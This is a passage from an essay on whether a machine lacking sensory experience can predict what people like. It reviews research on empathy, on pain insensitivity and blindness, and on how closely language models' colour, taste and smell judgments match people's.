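For Yudkowsky, the main advantage of simulation is that people don't have to work out a brain from scratch. *Empathic inference*, a short LessWrong page on the same idea, says the method takes far less work than modelling a brain as a physical system, but doesn't reveal the mechanisms behind people's reactions. So the neighbour may be able to predict the woman's response but not explain it, much like the machine with the bed-linen data. The page also warns that people misapply the method to nonhuman things, as when they take a hurricane for a sign of God's anger.

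In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky suggests that people depend on simulation partly because of how their brains are built. A person in a dark room cannot temporarily use her visual cortex for hearing, but a program can easily move its computing power from one job to another. This is partly why he expects an AI to model other minds directly.

### What the extra information is

The neighbour resembles the woman in most ways that matter for dinner, so she only has to learn how the woman differs from her. The machine has to learn those differences and also what the two have in common, which is the extra information it needs.

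Suppose that choosing the woman's dinner well takes eleven facts. Eight are true of nearly everyone:

- Very salty food is unpleasant.
- Burnt food tastes bitter.
- Sour milk is disgusting.
- Food can be too hot to eat.
- Chips are worse cold.
- Hunger makes food more enjoyable.
- People who are full may not want any more.
- A rich sauce becomes sickening after a while.

The other three facts are about the woman. She doesn't eat meat, she likes more chilli than most people do, and her stomach is upset today. The neighbour needs to be told only these three, while the machine needs to be told all eleven. The neighbour already knows the other eight from her own tongue, stomach and years of eating, though she may never have put some of them into words.

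The machine's disadvantage shrinks as it serves more people, because it has to learn shared facts, such as that sour milk is disgusting, only once. If there are *s* shared facts and *d* facts particular to each person, the neighbour needs to learn *dn* facts to cook for *n* people and the machine needs to learn *s* + *dn*. With eight shared facts and three particular to each person, the neighbour needs 3 facts and the machine 11 to cook for one guest. For a hundred guests, the neighbour needs 300 and the machine 308, which is less than 3% more.

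This count understates the machine's task in one respect, because the neighbour's sense of taste is more useful than a list. She can imagine anchovies with strawberry jam and recoil, even if she has never read about the combination. Thirty ingredients can make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, and nobody has written down how all of them taste. The machine would need general rules to predict the unrecorded combinations, or the whole table if no such rules exist, so the true size of *s* depends on how few rules can reproduce human taste.

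Neither possibility makes the strong conclusion true. If *s* is large, the information takes a lot of effort to obtain, but it would be impossible to obtain only if people had no way of passing it on.

### Mistaking oneself for everyone

The neighbour needs less information because she assumes the woman is like her, but she makes mistakes where that assumption is false. Suppose coriander tastes of soap to the neighbour. She leaves it out of the curry because she thinks nobody could want it, but the woman loves it. The neighbour now needs a fourth fact, and she may not realise this because she can't tell from her own reaction that it is unusual. A machine that had learned from a thousand diners would be less likely to make this mistake.

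People make similar assumptions about the meanings of words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed that the others shared their meaning.

A person's own reactions also change over time. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, describe an experiment by Campbell and colleagues in which people who heard the same joke several times became worse at predicting how funny others would find it, because they did not allow for how much their own amusement had faded. Ruttan and colleagues also discuss the hot-cold empathy gap, in which people who are calm or comfortable underestimate the influence of strong feelings. Dieters who are not hungry, for instance, underestimate how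 much hunger will affect what they choose to eat. Someone who has just eaten is therefore a poor model of a hungry person, including herself a few hours later.

The neighbour can still use her own tastes as a guide. If most people like about as much salt as she does, her preference is a good first guess at a stranger's.

### Judging pain without having felt it

A few people cannot feel physical pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested whether such people can judge how much pain others are in. If people judged pain only by simulating it, those who had never felt it should do badly.

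The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, describes the twelve patients and the tasks they did. The patients had felt no pain anywhere in their bodies since birth because of a fault in the nerves that usually carry pain signals to the brain. Pinpricks, hard pressure and temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees did not make them wince or pull away. They and a larger comparison group rated the pain of imaginary events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, on a scale from 1 to 10. They also judged faces that showed pain and watched clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a woman falling on a treadmill. The clips did not show the injured people's faces or include any cries.

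The patients' ratings of other people's pain in the written events did not differ from those of the comparison group, and the two groups were very similar at inferring pain from faces. The patients gave significantly lower pain ratings for the silent clips of accidents, and these ratings varied more from patient to patient. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

People can therefore judge pain from a description or a face without ever having felt it. Presumably the patients had learned from other people that dentists' drills hurt much more than mosquito bites, and they could read a grimace like anyone else. They went wrong when they had to infer pain from a physical event and nobody told or showed them how it felt. Simulation would help most with that inference. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who lack pain might greatly underestimate it in others, especially when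 there are few emotional cues.

The disadvantage varied among patients. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about how readily they share other people's emotions also gave higher pain ratings, for both the faces and the accidents. The comparison group showed no such link. Some patients had apparently found another way to take other people's pain seriously.

The study had only twelve patients, so it could easily have missed a small difference on the written events or the faces. It also compared the patients' ratings of the accidents with those of ordinary viewers, not with how much the gymnast said it hurt. The patients probably did underestimate her pain, but the ordinary viewers could also have misjudged it.

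Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron looked for the other way in a brain-imaging study published in 2009. They expected the patients to show less activity than usual in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex. Researchers supposed that these regions resonate automatically with other people's pain, according to a passage quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). The team also expected the patients to rely more on midline brain regions involved in taking another person's emotional perspective.

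*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which researchers scanned 13 patients who can't feel pain and 13 people with normal pain while they viewed injuries to body parts and faces in pain. The insula and mid-cingulate cortex were active in both groups. Danziger told Science News (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*) that the researchers had expected a huge difference and "saw the contrary". So activity in these regions while someone watches another person's injury is not good evidence that the watcher is replaying her own pain.

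Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores had more activity along the midline. Danziger described what they do as "far from automatic" and suggested that they might relate the injuries they saw to emotional pain they had felt themselves. Although the patients didn't feel physical pain, presumably all of them had felt sad, and Jarrett points out that grief and social exclusion also activate the insula and mid-cingulate cortex.

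People who lack a particular experience are an imperfect stand-in for a machine. They may still have been simulating others' feelings, using a related experience in place of the missing one, much as someone who has never seen cherry red could imagine it from knowing burgundy and fire red. A machine that had never felt anything would have no related experience to use.

Other evidence suggests that people who can feel pain do use their own pain system to some extent when they interpret pain in others, even though someone who has never had one can learn to manage in another way. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that when researchers used hypnosis to reduce people's own pain, their brains also responded less to seeing others in pain. The article also notes that patients who have never felt pain may have developed differently from childhood, so their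 brains may not show how other people's work. A weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean a less accurate judgment, since someone under hypnosis may still know that a broken leg hurts.

### Learning about appearance without sight

People born blind can hear any number of descriptions of colour, but unlike the patients reading a face, they cannot check those descriptions against anything they perceive.

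Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) studied which colours people judge to be similar and which they judge to be different. They compared people with normal colour vision, colour-blind people and people who were totally blind. When red-green colour-blind people judged colours by name alone, they arranged them roughly in the ordinary colour wheel, as people with normal colour vision do, even though they confused some of the colours when they saw them. The blind participants' judgments also kept some of this order, though less consistently. So people can learn at least some of the similarities between colours from how others talk about them.

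Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) studied what blind people know about how animals look. Twenty adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour.

Kim and colleagues took the pattern of mistakes to suggest that blind people work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are mammals and that they fly might infer that they have fur and are shaped like birds. Colour is harder to infer, because little else about an elephant implies that it is grey. If blind people instead learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, colour would be expected to be easier for them, because sighted people in the study found it the easiest of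 these features to put into words. It takes one word to say that an elephant is grey, but several sentences to describe the shape of its head.

In a later study, Kim, Bedny and other colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars. Both also gave similar explanations, such as that stop signs have to match because drivers need to recognise them, while a car can be any colour its buyer likes. The blind participants had learned a theory of colour that worked even for objects the researchers had made up. Their mistakes were mostly about arbitrary facts, which they could not have worked out by reasoning.

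A single sentence can correct a mistake of this kind. Arbitrary colour facts may be among the easier things to learn for a machine that has read millions of sentences about elephants and bananas. Xie and Alanwar compare a language model to a person born blind, because both learn about appearances from words. They argue that text contains words and the relations among them, but not what a sighted person sees when she hears those words. Even so, a machine could still learn which colours people think are alike, or that cars vary more in colour than stop signs do.

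The studies of blindness cover what blind people know about the colours of things and which colours are alike, so they do not show whether a blind person could choose a colour for the woman's bedroom wall. They do make it less plausible that a blind person would have no idea where to begin.

Like the people without pain, the blind participants lacked one kind of experience but shared nearly everything else with the people they were judging. In the dinner example, a person who cannot taste salt is missing one of the eight shared facts, and the other seven can help her fill the gap. A machine starts with none of the eight. The good performance of both groups shows that an interpreter can do without a particular experience, but not that one could do without all of them.

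### Having been through the same thing

If simulation works well, people who have been through an event should be especially good at reading others who are going through it. Sara Hodges and colleagues (2010) tested this with childbirth. They filmed 20 new mothers and showed the recordings to 20 women who had never been mothers, 20 who were pregnant with their first child and 20 who had just had their first child. The closer a woman's own experience was to the filmed mother's, the more concern she expressed. When the filmed mothers saw the viewers' responses, they also felt better understood by the women whose experience was closer to their own.

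But the women who had just given birth were no more accurate about what the filmed mothers were thinking and feeling, and they tended to project their own experiences onto those mothers. So how understood the filmed mothers felt was not a good guide to how well anyone understood them.

*Reading Between the Minds*, a related study with 161 participants, found that inferences were more accurate when they fitted the stereotype of a new mother. Someone might guess, for example, that the woman on the screen was thinking about how little she had slept. That guess requires only general knowledge about new mothers, which a person without children or a machine could also have. It would presumably be wrong if she was worrying about something less typical of new mothers, such as her tax return.

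Hodges and colleagues had only 20 women in each group, so they could have missed a modest advantage for the new mothers. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) criticised the study partly for this reason in *Different faces of empathy*, and they expected similar experience to help. They ran four studies with 803 participants in total. In the first, 207 Americans watched young women talk for two or three minutes about something upsetting, such as a fight with a parent or signs that a partner was cheating. The participants rated how strongly each woman felt each of ten emotions, including anger, fear and guilt. The researchers compared these ratings with the woman's own.

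Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants who said they were more familiar with the experience were less accurate. Those one standard deviation above average in familiarity tended to be nearly half a standard deviation less accurate (standardised coefficient −0.45). The same pattern appeared in the other three studies, two of which the researchers had preregistered by publishing their plans beforehand. In the second study, participants who also rated how they themselves would have felt were even less accurate. In the fourth, people who had been through a similar bad experience felt more distress of their own after watching, which seemed to partly explain their lower accuracy.

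Israelashvili and colleagues could not assign participants to go through a bad breakup, so those who had been through one may have differed from the rest in other ways. Their question about familiarity also counted events that had happened to someone the participant knew. In the first study, the women in the videos rated their own emotions about a year after the recording and may have forgotten some of what they had felt. Even so, the researchers replicated the finding with new videos, and others have reported something similar. According to the magazine Mindful, participants in a study by Kang who had been through the same kind of event as a speaker were worse at judging the speaker's emotions and remembered fewer details of the story. They may have been thinking about their own lives instead of listening.

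Having had a similar experience is therefore not enough to understand someone else's, and in these studies it did not help. But the participants could hear the speaker. Experience might still help someone guess how a breakup felt without hearing about it, as it seems to have helped people judge the silent accidents.

Having been through an experience may not make people kinder to others facing it. Ruttan and colleagues asked people taking part in a "polar plunge" into icy water in Chicago to read a story about Pat, who waits in his swimming trunks, decides he can't stand the cold and goes home. They randomly assigned the 54 participants to read it either before their own plunge or within the week after. Those who had already plunged reported less compassion for Pat, averaging 3.5 on a 7-point scale against 4.6 for those still waiting, and more contempt.

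They may have just learned that the water was not so bad. To test this explanation, Ruttan and colleagues asked students to judge an employee who became too exhausted to finish a tiring memory test, which involved memorising nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes. Students who were partway through the same test rated the employee's competence at 54 out of 100 on average. Those who had never taken it gave 47, and those who had taken it a week earlier gave 42. Both groups of test-takers knew what the test was like, but only those who were still tired judged the employee more generously.

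Ruttan and colleagues found the same order among 227 Americans who read about an unemployed man who gives up looking for work and sells drugs. People who were currently unemployed had the most compassion for him, followed by people who had never been unemployed, then people who had found work again. This last group also thought unemployment was easier to overcome, which partly explained their harsher judgments. The researchers suggest that people remember getting through a hardship but cannot bring back how it felt.

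These are mostly measures of sympathy, and someone can judge a failure harshly while understanding how the person feels. The difference in how hard people thought unemployment was to overcome is closer to a mistake about experience, though the study didn't independently measure the true difficulty. The harshness also had limits, since in another of the studies people who had endured a hardship had a more favourable view of someone who coped with it than people without the experience did.

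Most people do not expect this. When Ruttan and colleagues asked, participants predicted that people who had been through a hardship would be the kindest judges of someone who failed to get through it. The woman whose father has died might turn first to a friend who lost a parent years ago, and if she is coping badly, she could get less sympathy than she expects. A machine has no hardship of its own to misremember, but it may also underestimate how hard the first weeks of grief are if it learns about grief mainly from what people wrote once they had recovered.

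## How much about colours, tastes and smells is recorded in words

Premise 4 of the case against the machine is that anything people can tell it about an experience is incomplete or ambiguous. Researchers can test this fairly directly for perception by asking both people and a language model how alike two colours or two flavours are, then comparing the answers. If words leave out how things taste, a model that has read a great deal but never tasted anything should do badly. These tests don't measure which colours and flavours people like.

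### Measuring a similarity structure

A similarity structure is the pattern of which experiences people judge alike and which they judge different. To measure one for colours, researchers show people pairs of colours and ask how different the two look, for instance on a scale from 0 to 7. Suppose the average answers are 2 for red and orange, 5 for red and blue, and 6 for orange and blue. These ratings place red closer to orange than to blue, but they don't describe how red looks. With *n* colours there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to rate, so 93 colours make 4,278 pairs.

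A program can turn such ratings into a map by placing the colours people judged alike close together. The hues then form a ring, the familiar colour wheel.

For flavours, researchers sometimes count mistakes instead of asking for ratings. If p(x,y) is how often people take flavour x for flavour y, and p(x,x) is how often they identify x correctly, the similarity of the two is

s = √[ p(x,y) × p(y,x) / ( p(x,x) × p(y,y) ) ].

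Suppose people mistake sugar for an artificial sweetener 30% of the time, mistake the sweetener for sugar 20% of the time, and identify each correctly 60% of the time. The similarity is √((0.3 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.6)), or about 0.41. Two flavours that nobody confuses have a similarity of 0.

The simplest way to compare a model with people is to match their two sets of numbers pair by pair and calculate the correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

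Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and timbre, which is what makes a violin sound different from a flute. Each prompt contained three pairs with the ratings people had given them, followed by a new pair for the model to rate. The correlations with human judgments were highest for pitch (0.92 for GPT-4), loudness and colour. They were lower for consonants (0.57 for GPT-4), taste (0.54 for GPT-3.5) and timbre (0.42 for GPT-3.5).

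A low correlation can also mean that people disagree. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch and only 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as people on both. The researchers collected these two sets of ratings themselves, and the models could not have read them during training. The other four sets came from earlier publications.

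The pitch results show how much detail a model can pick up from text. Western listeners tend to hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than expected from their distance in pitch. The models' similarity ratings also spiked at exactly 12 semitones, or one octave, presumably because so many people have written about octaves.

Another of their experiments suggests that the models had learned about colour partly from the way people talk about it. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), a distinction that basic colour words in English do not make. Given 330 colours and a list of 15 Russian colour names, GPT-4 made this distinction, mostly choosing *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers chose them for 29 and 26. It was less accurate about the boundaries between colour names. In English, it preferred "turquoise" for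 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

### Matching colours without their names

A correlation can be high even if a model gets only the broad categories right. A model that treated reds as similar to each other and different from blues would get most pairs roughly right, even if it couldn't tell crimson from scarlet.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues used a harder test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). They removed the labels from both sets of ratings and had a program match the colours between the sets from the similarities alone.

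The three colours above show how this is possible. Suppose a model rates three unnamed colours and puts A and C 2 apart, B and C 5 apart, and A and B 6 apart. Only red and orange are 2 apart, so A and C must be those two and B must be blue. Orange is 6 from blue and red is 5 from blue, so A is orange and C is red. If all three distances had been equal, the names would have fitted in any order.

With 93 colours, the two sets of ratings never agree exactly, so the program looks for the best overall fit. Let D(i,j) be the difference people see between colours i and j, let D′(k,l) be the difference in the model's ratings between its colours k and l, and let Γ(i,k) be the weight the program gives to matching i with k. It looks for the weights that make

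Σ [ D(i,j) − D′(k,l) ]² × Γ(i,k) × Γ(j,l)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over every choice of i, j, k and l. If i goes with k and j goes with l, in other words, the distance between i and j should be close to the distance between k and l. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times for the comparison with GPT-4 and kept the best fit. Only then did they look at the labels to see how many colours the program had matched correctly.

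The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. For GPT-4 and the typical group, the program matched 85 of the 93 colours correctly (91.4%). A random guess would get one right (1.08%). For GPT-3.5, the program matched 11 correctly (11.8%), though many of the errors paired a colour with a similar one.

The models received each colour as a hex code, six characters that specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. This makes the result less impressive than it sounds, because a system could compare the numbers in two codes without knowing how colours look. Kawakita and colleagues therefore calculated the distances between the colours in RGB, the system the codes are based on, and in LAB, a colour space designed so that distances roughly reflect how different colours look to people. RGB matched 5 colours and LAB only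 4, or 4.3%. But LAB's correlation with the human ratings was 0.71, higher than GPT-3.5's 0.62 and close to GPT-4's 0.77. So GPT-4 was doing more than simple arithmetic on the codes, though most of the difference would not have been visible from the correlations alone.

GPT-4 still needed the hex codes, which did for it roughly what an instrument that reads wavelengths would do for Mary in her black-and-white room. People rarely describe colours by hex code, but a camera could supply one. When Kawakita and colleagues showed patches of colour instead of codes to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, its answers matched people's only slightly less well.

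GPT-4 did no better than chance with the colour-deficient group, matching one of the 93 colours. The people with typical colour vision did only a little better, matching 7. Red-green colour blindness comes in several forms, so the group's average may not describe any one person well. Suppose the woman whose bedroom needs painting is colour-blind. The machine might be wrong about how colours look to her, but so would her neighbour if the neighbour relied on her own eyes, and both would need to be told how she sees them. Kawakita and colleagues compared a single set of GPT-4 ratings with both groups, so their result doesn't show whether the model could judge as a colour-blind person would if asked to.

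### The senses compared

People write about colour and pitch in unusually exact terms. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers more of perception, comparing models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The human ratings came from two earlier projects with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some questions were not directly about a particular sense, such as how exciting a word is or whether it stands for something good or bad. Others asked how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, or by moving a body part such as the foot. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, answered the same questions. When the models answered that they had no body, the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

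Xu and colleagues then tested whether each model agreed with individual people at least as well as individual people agreed with one another. Across four models and seven non-sensory features, they found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of 4 of the 24 comparisons for the six senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4. GPT-4 did as well as a person on vision, touch, taste and internal sensations, but fell short on hearing and smell.

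The researchers suggest two reasons why the results were worst for movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first reason is right, more written descriptions could fix the problem.

In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models how strongly people experience each of 3,611 words through each sense. They report the results by sense, and the last column shows how well two groups of ten people agreed with each other.

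| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Internal sensations | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The correlations for taste and smell are low, but those for the two larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are about as high as those between people. Most words have little to do with taste, so their taste ratings bunch together near zero, and small disagreements can easily change their order. The human column is also a slightly easy standard, because the average of only ten people is noisy.

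The models also tended to give higher ratings than people did and to associate words with more of the senses. For "teatime", GPT-4o rated taste at 4.4 out of 5 and smell at 3.8, while people gave 2.7 and 1.8.

Ratings like these measure how strongly a sense is involved, not what the experience is like. Coffee and petrol could get the same score for smell, so a model could predict both scores correctly and still fail to distinguish the two smells. Marjieh and colleagues' questions about which flavours people confuse come closer to measuring what the experience is like, but they covered only ten flavours.

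In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about perceptual qualities, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin and which of four foods is least likely to taste bitter. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, while the graduate students who took the test got 86%. But on the questions about sounds, textures, tastes and smells alone, the model got 92% and the students 88%. So a system that had never eaten anything slightly outscored people on facts about what most things taste or feel like. Yang and colleagues had used the same model to help draft the questions, which may have favoured it, but GPT-4o scored 91%.

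The models did badly on the visual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60%, while the students scored 85%. The models had the most trouble picturing shapes, for example working out which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. People can imagine turning the figure and look at the result. Like the neighbour imagining anchovies with strawberry jam, they can produce an answer that nobody has written down. A program could work out the answer for the 7 by geometry, but no one has a comparable method for anchovies and jam.

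All the models in these studies are now several generations old. Text and images held enough information for the tasks the models succeeded at, but a failure could mean either that the information was missing or that the model was too weak to use it.

### Whether pictures help

Grounding is a link between a word or internal representation and sensory or bodily contact with what it stands for. If the models' weaknesses come from a lack of grounding, training them on images should help, at least with vision.

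Xu and colleagues found some evidence that learning from images brings a model's ratings closer to people's. Their earlier preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation with human ratings for vision was 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which learned from text, and 0.76 for GPT-4, which also learned from images. For ratings of how easy a thing is to picture, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91. For the foot and leg, which have less to do with vision, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. In the published study, how closely a feature was tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. It accounted for 26% when the study compared Gemini, which learned from images, with PaLM, which did not.

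But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and other comparisons suggest that the images don't explain its advantage. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the earlier models was about as large for pitch, which can't be learned from images, as for colour. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, did considerably worse than GPT-4 on vision. Xu and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

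Yang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, pairing text models with versions of the same models further trained with images. Across four pairs, the versions trained on images were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate on average. The researchers suggest that captioned still pictures teach a model what things look like on the surface but little about how they would look after being folded or turned.

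Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues, ask how much of what people learn through their senses is already recorded in language. If people have put most of what they see into words, a model trained on images may have only a small advantage over one trained on text alone. That would not show that seeing is unimportant, because someone had to see a pineapple's rough skin before anyone could write about it.

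A machine has to read a huge amount of text to collect this information. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. This supports the weak conclusion, that a machine needs more information from outside than a person does, but not the strong one, since people had already written the text for other reasons.

### Adding the missing information

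If premise 4 is true in the way the strong conclusion requires, adding information should eventually stop helping. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They fine-tuned the model, which means training it a little further, on 25,938 human ratings of 2,358 words for six senses and five parts of the body. They then tested it on 1,572 other words.

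The eleven ratings for each word formed a profile, and the researchers compared how similar different words' profiles were for the model and for people. The correlation between the model's similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's ratings correlated with people's above 0.8 on seven of the eleven features. For the word "shouter", the original model gave a fairly flat profile, while the fine-tuned one rated hearing and the mouth highly, as people do.

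The model had not seen ratings for any of the test words, so it must have learned something more general than a list of ratings. If a few thousand rated words improve predictions for other words, nobody has to write down every fact about every object. Some of what the model learned also carried over to other languages and features. Training on Dutch ratings of the six senses raised the correlation for English words to 0.58 and improved the model's ratings for movement, which the Dutch training had not covered.

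Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the human ratings, most of which were below 1 on a scale from 0 to 5 and so gave the model little to learn from. Asking people more detailed questions, and only about foods, might help.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with perception. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision correlated with people's at −0.08 in this study, but Lee and colleagues got 0.33 with the same model and ratings from the same human project. The two teams used different words and instructions, so fine-tuning may have partly corrected how the model interpreted the question or used the scale. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, which hardly improved its ratings. For touch, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on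 ratings. A person who learned more about textures from a quiz would presumably get better at rating them too.

Yang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o-mini on some of their questions raised its score on others from 58% to 79%. The same method did not significantly improve several of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. So extra information can close much of the gap, but how well this works depends on the model and on whether the training resembles the test.

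Sometimes a model has information that it doesn't use. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave picture captions to Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text, and told them to imagine seeing what the captions described. To compare the models' internal representations with those of a system trained only on images, they found the ten other captions closest to each caption in the language model, then counted how many of the corresponding pictures were also among the closest to that caption's picture in the image system.

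The instruction to see increased this overlap, and an instruction to hear increased the overlap with a system trained on sounds. One caption was only the name of a fried rice dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without the instruction, the caption's closest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea, because the model had written about places. When the model was told to imagine seeing the dish, it wrote about omelette and shrimp, and the neighbours were other foods. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the overlap, so the details had to suit the scene.

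A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also did slightly better at answering yes-or-no questions about pictures from their captions when it was told to imagine seeing, with its score rising from 64.8 to 67.1. This suggests that a model can have learned more from text than a poor answer to a plain question shows. But Wang and colleagues mostly compared one machine with another, so their results don't show that the model came any closer to how people see.

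### Smell

Smells are hard for a machine to learn about from words, because people rarely describe them in detail. They also have no equivalent of the hex codes that specify colours. A short formula can predict that red light mixed with green light looks yellow, but chemists cannot easily predict a smell from a molecule's structure. For example, carvone has two forms that are mirror images of each other, and one smells of spearmint while the other smells of caraway.

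Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions about smell. The models included OpenAI's GPT and o3 models, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek. Tasks included judging whether a molecule smells at all, which of two molecules smells stronger, and how alike two mixtures smell. The best model got 64.4% right, a modest result because more than half the questions had only two possible answers.

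Makri and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the names of the molecules and once with codes that describe their structure. All the models did better with names, by about 7 percentage points on average and by up to 19. They had apparently learned what people say about a substance such as vanillin, and could work out much less from its structure. This would be a serious weakness with a molecule that nobody has described. GPT-4's colour judgments don't have this problem, because a hex code can describe any colour, including one without a name.

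Other kinds of external information can fill some of this gap. According to Makri and colleagues, a specialised system trained on the structures of molecules and people's descriptions of their smells reached human-level performance at describing odours. This system could not smell either, but people had smelled many molecules and described them, and from this data it learned a pattern that no one could have stated in words. So for smell, text is incomplete in the way premise 4 says, but the premise covers everything people can give a machine from outside, including measurements and ratings collected for the purpose.

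### The same structure with different content

Even if two similarity structures matched perfectly, the experiences behind them could differ. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum. Suppose that red things look to Ann the way green things look to Beth, and the reverse, with the other colours changed to fit. Ann learned the word "red" from people pointing at tomatoes, so she calls tomatoes red. She also agrees with Beth that red is closer to orange than to blue. If all their judgments agree, their ratings would not reveal the difference in their experiences.

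Many swaps of colour experiences would be detectable. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, so someone whose experiences of the two were exchanged should find yellow things surprisingly dark. In Kawakita and colleagues' matching test, if rotating or reflecting the colour wheel had left all the rated distances between colours unchanged, the program would have had several equally good solutions and no way to pick out the correct one. It matched 85 of 93 colours correctly, which suggests that colours are arranged unevenly enough to be identified by their distances from one another. Part of the unevenness might come from which 93 colours the researchers chose.

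An uneven structure makes a hidden swap among familiar colours difficult, but Ann might instead have qualities that Beth has never experienced, arranged in the same uneven way, or she might have no experience at all. Kawakita and colleagues' program compared only distances, so it would have given the same 91.4% whether or not GPT-4 had anything like an experience of colour. A similarity structure leaves out the felt content of an experience (premise 1), and more ratings would not add it.

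The missing content could make a prediction wrong only if it affects something Ann does. Suppose first that it doesn't, and that she names, sorts, remembers and chooses colours exactly as Beth does in every situation, including new ones. A machine that predicts Beth correctly will then also predict Ann correctly.

Now suppose the content does affect behaviour. Perhaps the quality Beth experiences when she sees red makes anyone who experiences it restless. Beth is restless in red rooms. Ann experiences that quality when she looks at green, so she is calm in red rooms and restless in green ones. Anyone can discover this difference by watching Ann or asking her about the rooms. Until someone does, the machine may misjudge her feelings, since the colour ratings it has seen are the same for both women. But Beth is also likely to misjudge them, and with more confidence. If she imagines sitting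 in Ann's red room, she will feel restless and may advise Ann to repaint it.

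## Predicting which colours, foods and smells people like

Language models are fairly good at reproducing people's similarity ratings, in which orange is closer to red than to blue. These ratings leave out valence (how pleasant or unpleasant people find something), so a machine needs another source of information to predict what people like. Researchers have tried using people's feelings about coloured objects, the chemistry of smells and drinks, and other people's ratings of the same thing.

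### Colours and the things that have them

The psychologists Stephen Palmer and Karen Schloss proposed that people like a colour to the degree that they like the things that have it. In *An ecological valence theory of human color preference* (2010), they give the examples of blue, which people associate with clear skies and clean water, and brown, which people associate with faeces and rotten food. They compare liking colours to liking tastes. People cannot detect nutrients directly, but liking sweet things tends to lead them to food that is good for them. Liking certain colours might similarly lead them to good things.

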